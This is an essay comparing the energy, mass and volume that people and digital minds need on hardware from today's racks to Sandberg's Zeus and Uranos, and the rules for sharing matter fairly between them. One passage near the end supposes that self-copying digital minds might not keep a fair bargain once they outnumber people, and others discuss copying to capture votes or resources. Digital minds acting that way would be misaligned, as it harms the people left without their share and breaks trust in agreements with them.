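The ranking depends more on how much computation a mind needs. With 4-bit numbers, the share of the rack that performs 8 × 10^14 operations per second uses as much power as a body, and the share that performs 5 × 10^16 has as much mass. A mind that needs less computation than the first figure takes less energy and less mass than a body, and one that needs more than the second takes more of both. Only between the two figures do the rankings differ, because the mind takes more energy but less mass. The second figure is 62 times the first because the rack uses 62 times as much power per kilogram as a body. The reference mind is near the bottom of this range, and Carlsmith's plausible estimates for the brain extend past both ends.

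Comparing the rack with the brain alone gives an energy ratio of 0.16 and a mass ratio of 1.0. This comparison slightly favors the brain, because the rack's mass includes its power supplies and coolant while the brain's excludes the heart and lungs.

The energy ranking changes when the comparison includes all the energy a person uses, about 2,500 watts of fuel and electricity. With cooling and other overheads, the reference mind uses 159 watts of electricity, and a gas-fired power station that is 50 per cent efficient burns 318 watts of fuel to supply it. The person then uses about 8 times as much energy as the digital mind. The mass ratio is 1,800, because there are 140 tonnes of manufactured objects per person and the machine weighs 78 kilograms. With 16-bit numbers, the ratios fall to 1.3 for energy and 300 for mass. The digital mind now needs less of both, but the 16-bit energy result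 could easily reverse, because the machine's figures exclude mines and chip factories, and another 600 watts per mind would be enough to close the gap. Reversing the mass result would take about 140 more tonnes per mind.

Growing a person's food also uses about 400 kilowatts of sunlight, spread over 2,000 square metres of cropland. A solar farm for the reference mind would cover 13 square metres if the mind computes with 4-bit numbers. The person's food therefore takes about 150 times as much land, and about 150 times as much sunlight, because each square metre receives roughly the same amount of light.

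In orbit, humans and digital minds both have to bring their own power, cooling and structure. Per crew member, the International Space Station has a mass of 60 tonnes and a power supply of 11 to 13 kilowatts. By Turyshev's estimates for orbital data centres, the reference mind would need 4 to 7 kilograms and about 120 watts with 4-bit numbers. A crew member therefore needs around 100 times as much power and 8,000 to 15,000 times as much mass. The true gap could be a good deal smaller, because the station has actually been built and also contains laboratories, while the data centre is still a design.

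### Efficient processors with bulky memory

If a digital mind on hardware like today's used less energy than a person but needed more mass, the most likely reason would be its memory. An emulation that stored one byte for each of the brain's synapses in GPU memory would fill five GB300 racks, which together weigh 7.5 tonnes. With present chips, those racks would also use far more energy than a person.

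Processors have been improving faster than memory capacity, though. At the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for silicon, the reference mind's arithmetic would take 0.2 watts. If the memory stayed as heavy as it is now but drew almost no power when idle, the machine would use about a five-hundredth of a human body's power (an energy ratio of about 500) but weigh more than 100 times as much (a mass ratio of about 0.009).

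Solid-state drives could hold the same data in a few kilograms, but retrieving it would take much longer. The ranking therefore reverses only if the mind must keep all its synapses in fast memory and that memory has not become much lighter.

### Zeus and Uranos

In the far future, computers might come close to Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. If each operation erases one bit and releases only that much heat, Sandberg's two designs, Zeus (a cold, solid sphere) and Uranos (a warm swarm around a star), give different results.

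Zeus can erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, enough for 2.6 × 10^17 reference minds. Dividing its power and mass among them gives each mind 4 × 10^-8 watts and 4 × 10^7 kilograms. A human body uses 2.6 billion times as much power as one of these minds, but each mind requires as much mass as 550,000 people.

Counting more of the matter that supports each person does not easily change this ranking. Biosphere 2 held 3,700 tonnes of soil, water and air per person, only a tenth of the mass of a mind in Zeus. Counting the whole Earth would change the ranking, because its 6 × 10^24 kilograms come to 7 × 10^14 kilograms for each person alive, about 20 million times the mass of a mind in Zeus. But the Earth's interior mainly supplies gravity, which people could get from a spinning settlement instead, while the interior of Zeus carries the machine's signals. Counting Zeus's interior and leaving out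 the Earth's is therefore defensible, though this choice decides the ranking.

Uranos can erase 7.9 × 10^45 bits per second, so each reference mind needs 4 × 10^-6 watts and about 22 milligrams of matter. A human body needs 26 million times as much energy and about 3 million times as much mass. The digital advantage is about eight times smaller in mass than in energy because Uranos uses 0.18 watts per kilogram and a body uses 1.4. If the human side also includes everything people have manufactured, people use only 0.018 watts per kilogram, and the digital advantage is ten times larger in mass than in energy.

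The figure of 22 milligrams holds only if Uranos has enough processors to use its whole erasure budget. With the corrected node count and one processor per node, it could perform only 2 × 10^45 operations per second, and each mind would need 85 milligrams. The mass ratio would still be about 800,000.

Compact, hot machines give digital minds a larger advantage over humans in mass than in energy, even when only the human body is counted. Drexler's sugar-cube computer, with 100 kilograms of cooling equipment, runs a million reference minds on 100,000 watts. A human body uses 1,000 times as much energy as one of these minds and has 700,000 times as much mass.

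Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is the extreme case. It is a ball of quark matter, the densest material he considers, with a radius of 100 kilometres and half the mass of a globular star cluster. Chronos runs at about a billion kelvin, so erasing each bit releases at least 10^-14 joules, and the reference mind needs about ten watts. But at Sandberg's rate of 7 × 10^53 erasures per second for the whole ball, the mind needs only 0.7 grams of it. The energy ratio is 10 and the mass ratio about 100,000. Chronos is useful mainly as a calculation, because without rotation a body of that mass would become a black hole at a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, and Sandberg relies on an enormous spin to hold it up.

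### Why minds in Zeus need so much mass

Zeus's heavy minds are a result of its low temperature and its size. As a sphere warms, the heat it can radiate rises faster than the heat from each erasure, and Sandberg finds that the erasure rate grows as T³r², where T is the temperature and r the radius. Mass grows as r³, so the mass per mind is proportional to r/T³. For a sphere as dense as Zeus and a reference mind that erases one bit per operation, this works out at

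mass per mind ≈ 190 r/T³ kilograms,

with r in metres and T in kelvin. At 4 K the true figure is about half as large again, because surrounding space at 3 K sends back about a third of the heat.

Warming Zeus to 300 K would reduce the mass per mind to about 60 kilograms, slightly less than a human body. Each mind would then need 2.9 microwatts, 75 times as much power as before but still far less than a person uses. Zeus's low temperature saves very little energy per mind and requires an enormous amount of matter.

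Builders could also keep the temperature at 4 K and divide the sphere into smaller ones. Spheres with a radius of 16 metres would need 70 kilograms per mind, the same as a human body, if they were far enough apart to radiate freely. The total mass would not change, but the machine would take up more space and signals between its parts would take longer.

### Zeus with reversible computing

With reversible computing, the ranking would not reverse in Zeus, even at 4 K. With the corrected node count, Zeus could perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second if it erased almost no information. Each reference mind would then need 0.2 kilograms and 2 × 10^-16 watts. A human body has 350 times that mass and uses 5 × 10^17 times that power.

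Zeus does not need to run at full speed to match a human body on mass. The mass ratio reaches 1 when the machine erases one bit for every 550,000 operations. One erasure for every 275 operations would be enough to match the 140 tonnes of manufactured objects per person, and one for every ten would match Biosphere 2.

Making a program reversible adds steps. With plenty of memory, Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps, which would raise the mass per mind to 0.4 kilograms. In the earlier example, with room for only 11 saved states, it takes about 58 times as many steps, so each mind would need 12 kilograms and the mass ratio would fall to 6.

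Input from outside also uses up the erasure budget. If each mind took in 10 million unpredictable bits a second and later erased them, Zeus could support about 2.6 × 10^25 minds, at just under 0.4 kilograms each. Communication inside the machine could be a more serious problem. A mind of 0.2 kilograms would occupy 1,000 nodes, and if each bit sent between them dissipated kT as heat, the mind's share of the power would allow only about four million bits a second. Sending 100 times as many bits with the same loss per bit would take 20 kilograms per mind, which is still less than the mass of a human body.

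If Norton is right that every completed step creates entropy, a mind cannot avoid creating it by erasing nothing. At odds of a thousand to one that each step completes, a mind in Zeus would need about 4 × 10^8 kilograms even without erasure, ten times as much as it needs with one ordinary erasure per operation. Whether Zeus supports more minds per kilogram than the human body therefore depends partly on whether Norton is right, which physicists have not settled.

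### Larger and smaller digital minds

The figure of 10^15 operations per second for the reference mind could be too high or too low by a factor of a thousand or more. The table shows how such an error would change the ratios between the mind and a human body, with energy listed first and mass second.

| Operations per second needed | GB300 rack, 4-bit | Uranos, one erasure per operation | Zeus, one erasure per operation | Zeus, reversible at full speed |
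|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 800; 50,000 | 3 × 10^10; 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^12; 0.002 | 5 × 10^20; 350,000 |
| 10^15 | 0.8; 50 | 3 × 10^7; 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^9; 2 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^17; 350 |
| 10^18 | 0.0008; 0.05 | 3 × 10^4; 3,000 | 3 × 10^6; 2 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^14; 0.35 |

Changing the size of the mind changes its energy and mass ratios by the same factor. With one erasure per operation, Zeus's minds always need less energy and more mass than a body, and Uranos's always need less of both. The ranking is less robust for the reversible version of Zeus, where a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second takes 200 kilograms, so mass again reverses the energy ranking. On today's rack, energy and mass would both favour the machine if the mind were a thousand times smaller than estimated, and the person if it were a thousand times larger.

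Erasing more bits has the same effect on Uranos and the ordinary version of Zeus as making the mind larger. The bottom row shows the reference mind's ratios at 1,000 erased bits per operation, which is closer to what ordinary arithmetic erases.

Uranos also depends on hardware that works near Landauer's limit. With Drexler's less efficient processors, each reference mind would need 0.1 watts and 0.6 kilograms of the same swarm. A person would need 1,000 times as much energy and about 120 times as much mass. With hardware only as efficient as a GB300 rack, each mind would need 122 watts and almost 700 kilograms of the swarm, and a person would need less of both.

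### Human air and machine wiring

A 70-litre body fills less than 0.3 per cent of the 25-cubic-metre cabin that NASA's panel judged acceptable. Most of the rest is air, which weighs about 30 kilograms. Dividing the cabin's volume by the reference mind's 1.5 litres of rack space gives a ratio of about 17,000, but this compares a living space with a bare machine.

Racks also need space around them for aisles, pipes and air. The reference mind's share of the Abilene buildings is about half a cubic metre with 4-bit numbers and three cubic metres with 16-bit numbers. Hong Kong's median home has 16 square metres of floor per person, or about 40 cubic metres if the ceilings are 2.5 metres high. That is about 80 times the mind's share with 4-bit numbers and 13 times its share with 16-bit numbers.

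In larger machines, the volume ratio can be higher or lower than the energy ratio, depending on whether coolant is counted. The circuits in Sandberg's sphere of one-kilometre radius produce about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, 43 times as much as a human body, so counting only the circuits would make the volume ratio 43 times the energy ratio. But coolant pipes fill nearly all of the sphere, which as a whole produces only about 300 watts per cubic metre. Counting the whole sphere makes the volume ratio about a fifth of the energy ratio.

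Radiators matter just as much for small machines in space. Drexler's one-cubic-centimetre computer needs about 220 square metres of radiator at 300 K. Panels one centimetre thick would take up 2.2 cubic metres, about two million times the computer's volume. Divided among the computer's million minds, that would be only about two cubic centimetres each, about 1/32,000 of the volume of a human body.

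Wiring fills most of Zeus. At one erasure per operation, each mind's share of the volume is about 12,000 cubic metres, compared with 6,900 for a resident of the Stanford torus and 22,500 for a resident of Biosphere 2. A mind in Zeus needs ten times as much mass as a resident of Biosphere 2 but only about half the volume, because Zeus is solid and Biosphere 2 was mostly air.

Replacing the solid links in Zeus with beams of light would reduce its mass but not its volume, which would stay at 12,000 cubic metres per mind. The nodes alone weigh about 19 tonnes per mind, so a version with a very light frame could need far less mass per mind than either Biosphere 2 or the 140 tonnes people have manufactured per person. Each mind's share would still weigh much more than a human body.

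For Uranos, volume has no clear meaning. The material for each mind would fill about six cubic millimetres, but each mind's share of the mostly empty sphere inside the swarm's orbit would be about 1,800 cubic metres. The area that catches sunlight is a better measure of what the swarm uses up. Even if the swarm covered the whole sphere at its orbital distance, each mind's share of the area would be only about 0.04 square millimetres.

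### Published counts of future lives

Several authors have estimated how many biological and digital lives the same region of space could support. The ratio of the two counts may not measure the advantage of one kind of life over the other, because different resources may limit each count.

*How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), bases its estimate of biological lives on the number of habitable planets. It assumes that one star in ten has a planet people could inhabit, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. This gives about 10^35 lives across all the stars a civilisation could reach. The estimate of digital lives is based on energy, assuming that collectors around each star power computers running near Landauer's limit for as long as the star keeps its brightness. According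 to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group page on the book, these computers could perform at least 10^85 operations in total, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives.

The count of digital lives is 10^23 times the count of biological ones, but only part of that gap comes from energy use per life. Bostrom's figures imply 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second over a century. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, that rate takes about a thousandth of a watt. A human body uses about 100,000 times as much, and a person's share of the world's energy use is nearly three million times as much. Most of the remaining gap comes from assuming that biological people live on planets. The biological count averages 100 million people per star, who use almost none of its light, and the planets support people for only part of a typical star's lifetime.

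Bostrom considers matter mainly when he estimates how many humans there could be. He notes that future people could take apart uninhabitable planets and collect interstellar gas and dust to build more places to live. Building O'Neill cylinders (large rotating space settlements) would add many more orders of magnitude to that estimate. He does not divide matter among the digital minds, but if every star had as much usable matter around it as Sandberg estimates the Sun has, each of Bostrom's emulations would have about 0.4 grams.

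Bostrom also suggests that reversible computing, or waiting for the universe to cool, could raise the digital count. Colder computers use less energy but need more mass or more time to do the same work. For solid spheres of a fixed size, running at a tenth of the temperature cuts the energy per erasure to a tenth, but keeping up the same total rate of erasure takes 1,000 times the mass. A civilisation that waited for the universe to cool might have many more years to use each kilogram, so the extra mass need not reduce the total number of lives.

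Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, uses energy to estimate both the biological and the digital population of the Solar System. For biological life, he multiplies an Earth population of 11 billion by two billion, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. This gives about 2 × 10^19 people. For digital life, he assumes that 1 per cent of the Sun's output is available and that each mind runs on 20 watts, like a human brain, which gives about 10^23 minds. The digital count is about 5,000 times the biological one.

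Each biological person in this estimate has about 18 million watts of sunlight, because Newberry starts from the whole Earth's sunlight rather than the energy people use. If people also received 1 per cent of the Sun's output as electricity and each used ten kilowatts, mostly to grow food under lamps, the Solar System could power 4 × 10^20 people and the energy ratio would fall to about 500.

Matter might become the tighter limit for those people if they built heavily shielded homes. Sandberg's estimate of the Solar System's usable matter comes to about 425 tonnes for each of 4 × 10^20 people, enough for the lightest settlement designs but less than half of what the Stanford torus needs per person with its shield. Newberry's own 2 × 10^19 people would have about 8,000 tonnes each, more than twice as much as Biosphere 2 held per person. His 10^23 digital minds would have 1.7 tonnes each, well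 above the 78 kilograms per mind estimated for today's 4-bit hardware with its building and power station. Those minds would run out of energy before matter.

For the Milky Way, Newberry gives 10^25 biological people and 10^34 digital minds, a billion times as many. Most of this gap comes from an arithmetic error. He multiplies the Solar System's biological population, 2 × 10^19, by the galaxy's 10^11 stars, which should give 2 × 10^30 rather than 10^25. With the corrected figure, the digital count is again about 5,000 times the biological one.

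Newberry's figure for the Earth contains a smaller error. He gets 140 trillion digital minds by dividing the available power by 12 watts, although he says each mind uses 20 watts. Dividing by 20 watts gives about 87 trillion, or 8,000 times the biological population.

Newberry's model lets readers enter one figure for how efficiently digital minds use resources compared with biological life. He uses a billion in a worked example for a sceptical reader. A single figure is enough if energy limits both kinds of life, but not if energy limits the digital minds and matter limits the people.

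### Conditions for a reversal

A digital mind can need less energy than a person but more mass if its hardware uses too little power per kilogram. This happens in very cold, solid machines that erase often, and in machines with efficient processors but heavy memory. A digital mind can also need more energy than a person but less mass if its hardware uses much more power per kilogram than the person does, as today's racks do compared with a body. Changing what counts as part of the person can remove either reversal in the ranking.

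All digital figures in the table are for a reference mind. A dash means the two sides have no matching measure of volume.

| Human side | Digital side | Energy ratio | Mass ratio | Volume ratio | Does mass reverse the energy ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | GB300 rack, 4-bit | 0.8 | 50 | 47 | Yes, in favour of the machine |
| Body | GB300 rack, 16-bit | 0.14 | 8 | 8 | Yes, in favour of the machine |
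| All fuel, electricity and manufactured objects | GB300 rack with building and gas-fired station, 4-bit | 8 | 1,800 | — | No |
| Body | Processors at the silicon limit, with five racks of memory | 500 | 0.009 | 0.009 | Yes, in favour of the person |
| Body | Drexler's computer with cooling | 1,000 | 700,000 | 32,000 | No |
| Body | Uranos, one erasure per operation | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^6 | — | No |
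| Body | Zeus, one erasure per operation | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-6 | Yes, in favour of the person |
| Biosphere 2 | Zeus, one erasure per operation | 10^13 | 0.1 | 2 | Yes, in favour of the person, though not in volume |
| Body | Zeus, reversible at full speed | 5 × 10^17 | 350 | 1,100 | No |

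## From physical need to a fair share of matter

Measuring needs in kilograms instead of joules can change whether a person or a digital mind appears to need more. How this affects their fair shares depends on the rule for dividing the stock of matter. Three simple rules are to give everyone the same number of kilograms, to give each what they need, and to divide matter in whatever way produces the most well-being.

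Suppose 10,000 people share 20 million tonnes of matter, about twice the mass of the Stanford torus. Each person needs 1,010 tonnes, as in the torus, so together they need about half of it. Each digital mind needs 78 kilograms, the estimate for a reference mind on 4-bit hardware, including its share of the building and power station.

### Equal kilograms per head

With one digital mind among the 10,000 people, an equal division gives everyone about 2,000 tonnes of matter. The mind can run on 78 kilograms, so its share is enough for about 25,600 copies of itself. If each copy counts as a separate claimant, the next division is among some 35,600 claimants and gives each 560 tonnes, little more than half of what a person needs.

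If a stock M is divided equally among H people and N digital minds, each gets M/(H + N). This share falls below a person's need h once N exceeds M/h − H, which is about 9,800 here. Digital minds can keep copying themselves until each share falls to 78 kilograms. By then there are 256 million claimants, and each person's share is only about eight kilograms more than the mass of their own body.

The same thing happens to the equal stipend that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, a tax-funded basic income. They write that to keep it above human subsistence, society would have to favour humans over digital minds of at least equal moral status, restrict copying, or both.

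Voting has the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that under a rule of "one AI instance, one vote", most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that makes duplicates might have to share its own vote with them. If the same rule applied to matter, the original mind would divide its 2,000 tonnes among its copies, and everyone else's share would stay the same. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest quotas, or requiring a parent to post a bond large enough to meet its offspring's needs before creating them.

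They defend such limits by imagining that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, so restricting digital copying need not discriminate against digital minds. However, a copy doesn't choose to be made, and we don't usually think a child's claim on the public shrinks because its parents had many children. A bond protects the copy better than a rule that divides the parent's share afterwards, because the bond guarantees support before the copy exists.

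It may also be unclear how many persons to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that an artificial person could split into any number of identical duplicates and later merge back into one. They doubt that such a system contains a definite number of persons. If it doesn't, "equal kilograms per head" doesn't determine how to divide the matter.

Equal shares of matter also don't give equal amounts of life. The first mind could use its 2,000 tonnes to think faster instead of copying itself. If its speed kept rising in proportion to its hardware, it would live about 25,600 subjective years for every year a human lived.

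### Shares by need

Dividing by need gives a person 1,010 tonnes and a digital mind 78 kilograms, so the person gets 13,000 times as much. Mathers argues in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that this kind of inequality can be fair. Many states pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people think this discriminates against the others. If people need more to survive than digital minds do, a government could pay people a higher basic income without treating digital minds as inferior.

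Shulman and Bostrom consider an unequal payment rationed by benefit, so that each payment goes where it supports the most life. This favours whoever is cheapest to support, whereas Mathers's proposal gives more to whoever is most expensive.

Dividing matter by need works only while the stock covers everyone's needs. In the example, 9.9 million tonnes remain after the people have their share, enough for 127 million digital minds. With ten times as many minds, the total need would be more than five times the stock. Cutting every share in the same proportion would leave each person with about 185 tonnes and each mind with 14 kilograms.

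Such a cut would be far worse for the people. A digital mind with less hardware may still be able to run, but more slowly, as long as its memory fits, while a person can't survive on a fifth of a habitat. This is a reason to cut the digital shares first. But if the aim is to keep as many minds running as possible, there would be a reason to cut the human shares first, since 1,010 tonnes supports either one person or 13,000 digital minds.

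Digital minds can therefore use a lot of matter in total even if each one needs little. They use as much as the human population once they outnumber it by the advantage ratio, which in the example happens at about 130 million minds. On Earth, with 140 tonnes of manufactured objects per person and 78 kilograms per mind, it would happen at about 15 trillion minds.

The unit used to measure shares matters most for minds like those in Zeus, Sandberg's cold sphere. Each needs 40,000 tonnes of matter but almost no power if it erases one bit per operation. Such a mind's claim would be 40 times that of a resident of the torus if measured in kilograms, but negligible if measured in joules.

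Those 40,000 tonnes depend on the design, though, and minds in warmer or smaller spheres would need far less. People too might need only 16 to 19 tonnes each in a low orbit. Before treating a figure as a need, we should ask whether a lighter design would serve the same mind equally well and who would bear the burden of the change.

### The greatest total well-being

A simple utilitarian divides matter to maximize total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on this view, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

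Mass alone doesn't lead to this conclusion. We also need to know how much well-being each extra kilogram produces. Suppose first that the population is fixed and that well-being rises with the logarithm of the matter a mind has to spare, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If a digital mind uses each kilogram a thousand times as effectively as a person, its well-being from m kilograms is

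ln(1,000m) = ln 1,000 + ln m.

The first term is constant, so the mind gains as much from another kilogram as a person with the same amount to spare. The total is greatest when everyone has equal spare matter, so the mind's greater efficiency does not increase its share of spare matter.

If well-being instead rises with the square root of spare matter, the best shares are proportional to efficiency, so each digital mind should get a thousand times as much as each person. If well-being rises in direct proportion to matter, the digital minds should get all of it.

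People can also lose everything under the logarithmic rule if creating new minds is allowed. If a year of life is equally good for a person and a digital mind, replacing one person with 13,000 digital minds increases the total, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining person.

Some philosophers hold that we have no duty to create happy beings, only to benefit those who exist. On that view, nobody has to turn a person's matter into new minds. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version also removes any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, a conclusion most people reject. The view also doesn't protect people's matter from the claims of digital minds that already exist.

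When matter and energy are both scarce, which mind needs the fewest resources overall depends on how much matter a continuous watt is worth. The reference mind's share of a GB300 rack needs 22 more watts than a human body but 69 fewer kilograms, so it needs fewer resources overall unless a watt is worth more than about three kilograms of matter. A mind in Zeus needs fewer resources than a body only if a watt is worth more than 400 tonnes.

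### Efficient minds and numerous minds

Super-beneficiaries are by definition individuals, yet Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction as one way for digital minds to become them. Mathers objects that this confuses total well-being with efficiency. A large population of digital minds may produce more well-being than humanity, but that doesn't make any one of them more efficient than a person, or the group more efficient per kilogram than humanity.

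The objection is right about the definition. The best reply is that fast copying changes how well a group can use extra matter. Suppose another 1,010 tonnes becomes available. Dividing it among the 10,000 people gives each of them 101 kilograms more, which makes almost no difference to someone who already has 1,010 tonnes. A digital population can immediately use it to support new lives. This holds even if each digital mind needs as much matter as a person, because people take years to raise a new adult.

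So the group can gain more from each extra kilogram even when no individual in it is unusually efficient. This reply works only if new lives add value, which is false on the views about existing people.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, found a similar split between groups and individuals. The median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. Yet most participants doubted that individual digital minds with over a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. The questions assumed that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. The survey did not ask about welfare per kilogram.

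If the pressure on human shares comes from the number of digital minds, limits on copying can relieve it. If it comes from a few minds that each gain enormously from every kilogram of matter, such limits won't help, and people would need a guaranteed share.

### One ten-thousandth of which stock?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. From a utilitarian point of view, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as the first, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

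The size of a 0.01 per cent share depends on how much matter is being divided. If the total is Sandberg's 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of solar-system matter, humans would get about a quarter of the mass of the Moon. Divided among 8.1 billion people, that is about 2 × 10^12 kilograms each, which is the mass of a rocky asteroid roughly a kilometre across and two million times what a resident of the torus needs.

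A different inventory gives a larger share. Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, puts the total mass of everything except the Sun at 462 Earth masses, 16 times Sandberg's figure. Most of that mass is in the giant planets, whose hydrogen and helium Sandberg left out.

On Earth the same percentage is a disaster. The table applies it to several stocks.

| Stock | One person's part of 0.01 per cent | For comparison |
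|---|---|---|
| Solar-system matter without the Sun, hydrogen and helium | 2 × 10^12 kg | 1,010 tonnes in the Stanford torus |
| All solar-system matter except the Sun | 3 × 10^13 kg | The same |
| The Sun's output | 5 × 10^12 W | 2,500 W of fuel and electricity today |
| The Earth's surface, including oceans | 6 m² | 2,000 m² of cropland today |
| The Earth's land | 1.8 m² | 4 m² per prisoner in a shared cell |
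| Everything people have manufactured | 14 kg | 140 tonnes today |

Shulman and Bostrom were thinking of a future vastly wealthier than the present, so they were not proposing to give each person six square metres of the Earth. But a treaty that adopted their percentages without naming the stock they apply to could give each person either an asteroid or less room than a prison cell. For 0.01 per cent of the stock to provide 1,010 tonnes per person, the stock must be at least 8 × 10^19 kilograms, less than a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The compromise is generous to people once industry has spread well beyond the Earth. Until then, people would need a far larger percentage, since today's cropland alone covers 11 per cent of the land.

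Another way to protect people would be to reserve the whole Earth for them. That would give them about 3.5 per cent of Sandberg's stock of matter but only one two-billionth of the Sun's light. This is 350 times the compromise share of matter but a tiny fraction of the compromise share of energy.

Mathers also finds the 90 per cent figure unexplained. The reasoning is presumably that very rich people gain little from more wealth, but Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that a richer world might invent expensive new ways to be happy. The size of the loss depends on how quickly the gains diminish. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of matter and is zero at the torus's 1,010 tonnes. A person with 2 × 10^12 kilograms then has only 61 per cent of the well-being they would have with 10,000 times as much. To reach 90 per cent, well-being has to level off more sharply than a logarithm, which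 is plausible because anyone would find it hard to benefit from a second asteroid's worth of matter.

Digital minds might not keep the bargain once they outnumber people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain why this is a problem for the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people have reason to accept fair terms partly because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and short of resources. Minds that copy themselves and live on computing power and energy may not be in that position, and may have no need to cooperate fairly even if they can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the arrangement, though they recognise that engineering a mind to consent may be wrong.

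### Why measure shares in kilograms at all?

Anyone can measure mass with a scale, whatever they believe about consciousness, but there is no agreed way to compare a person's pleasures with a machine's. Preferences are no easier to compare, because theories of choice define the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Shulman and Bostrom note that giving every agent's preferences equal weight could make a thermostat count as much as a complex mind.

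Measuring shares in kilograms avoids these disputes and prevents one kind of cheating. If shares depended on desire, a company could enlarge its digital minds' claims by designing them to want things more intensely. If every mind gets the same number of kilograms, stronger desires don't enlarge its share, though a company can still claim more matter by making copies.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a deeper reason to prefer measures like this. They argue that, on Rawls's view, a state should distribute goods that help citizens pursue whatever they value, such as rights, opportunities and income, without inspecting citizens' inner lives to decide how much each deserves. They extend this to AI systems that have a sense of justice and can form their own idea of a good life. They think such systems would be persons even if they felt nothing, although they don't believe any current AI system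 qualifies.

But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not conclude that everyone should get the same bundle of goods. An artificial person has no use for health care, for example, but may need someone to maintain its hardware. Matter is at most one part of such a bundle, and a mind can't do much with its matter without electricity or the legal right to use it.

A kilogram of one material can also be far more useful than a kilogram of another. Suppose the torus's shield is made of slag worth a cent per kilogram, while computing hardware is worth $2,000 per kilogram. The 990 tonnes of shield for one person are then worth $9,900, and the 1.4 kilograms of rack for one reference mind are worth $2,800. The person's share is about 700,000 times the mind's by mass but only 3.5 times by value. With 16-bit numbers, the mind needs 8.3 kilograms of rack, worth $16,600, which is more than the person's shield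 is worth.

The usefulness of a share also depends on where it is. If 0.01 per cent of the Earth's mass were divided equally among all people, each would get 74 million tonnes, nearly all of it hot rock and iron too deep to reach. Measuring shares by volume has the same problem, because a cubic metre of empty space near the Sun is useful for the light that crosses it, while a cubic metre in a city is useful for what is nearby.

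The choice of unit also helps some minds and harms others, even though measuring mass requires no view on what makes a life go well. Equal shares by mass favour minds that run on small, hot machines, while equal shares by energy favour those that run on large, cold ones.

### Equal shares by value

Left-libertarians have developed one of the most detailed theories of how to share natural resources equally. In *Why Left-Libertarianism is not incoherent, indeterminate, or irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka (2005) describe left-libertarianism as the view that agents fully own themselves, while natural resources such as land, minerals and air belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense. On this view, being the first to claim or work on a resource does not give anyone a full right to it.

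In *Peter Vallentyne’s Reply to Eric Mack*, Vallentyne (2013) favours measuring shares by "competitive value" rather than by mass. Competitive value is the price that rights over an unimproved resource would fetch in a suitable auction or free market. He notes that Steiner and the economist Henry George take the same general approach. The price excludes what people have added by their work, so the owner of a computer would owe something for the site and the raw materials, but not for the skill that went into the chip.

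A small auction shows how this differs from dividing by weight. Suppose 100 people and 900 digital minds each have one token to spend on 1,000 tonnes of rock and one tonne of copper. The people want only rock and the minds want only copper, so each person gets ten tonnes of rock and each mind gets about 1.1 kilograms of copper. A person's share has 9,000 times the mass of a mind's share, but each costs one token and nobody would want to swap.

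The auction protects people much less if both groups want the same thing. Suppose it instead sells a square kilometre of sunny land, which the people want for farms and the minds want for solar panels. With equal tokens, each claimant gets 1,000 square metres. If the minds become a thousand times more numerous, each claimant gets about one square metre. Equal value therefore accounts for differences between kinds of matter, but it doesn't stop copying from shrinking each person's share.

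Left-libertarians also disagree about what an equal share is. Steiner's version gives everyone resources of equal value. Otsuka's gives everyone resources that offer an equally good opportunity for well-being, so a person who needs more resources because of a disability can claim more. Under this rule, people with bulky bodies could claim more than compact digital minds, but someone would again have to compare their well-being. A third version lets individuals own natural resources only with society's collective consent. Vallentyne calls this version implausible in *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*. If a majority vote counted as consent, the minds that copied themselves fastest could form a majority and control everyone's access to matter.

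Under self-ownership, a person's 70 kilograms of body are theirs and don't count towards their share of nature. If a digital mind owns its hardware in the same way, its machine shouldn't count either. That seems reasonable for 1.4 kilograms of rack, but it would exempt 40,000 tonnes for a mind in Zeus. In *Left-Libertarianism*, the review that prompted the 2005 paper, Fried had already questioned whether self-ownership has any definite content. Its scope is even less clear when a mind can move from one machine to another.

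Many libertarians limit private ownership with John Locke's condition that people who take unowned things must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Taken literally, this condition can't be met if the number of claimants can grow without limit, because no finite stock leaves enough for all of them. Robert Nozick sometimes used a weaker version, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* explain, requires only that private property make no one worse off than they would be under a system in which everyone may use everything.

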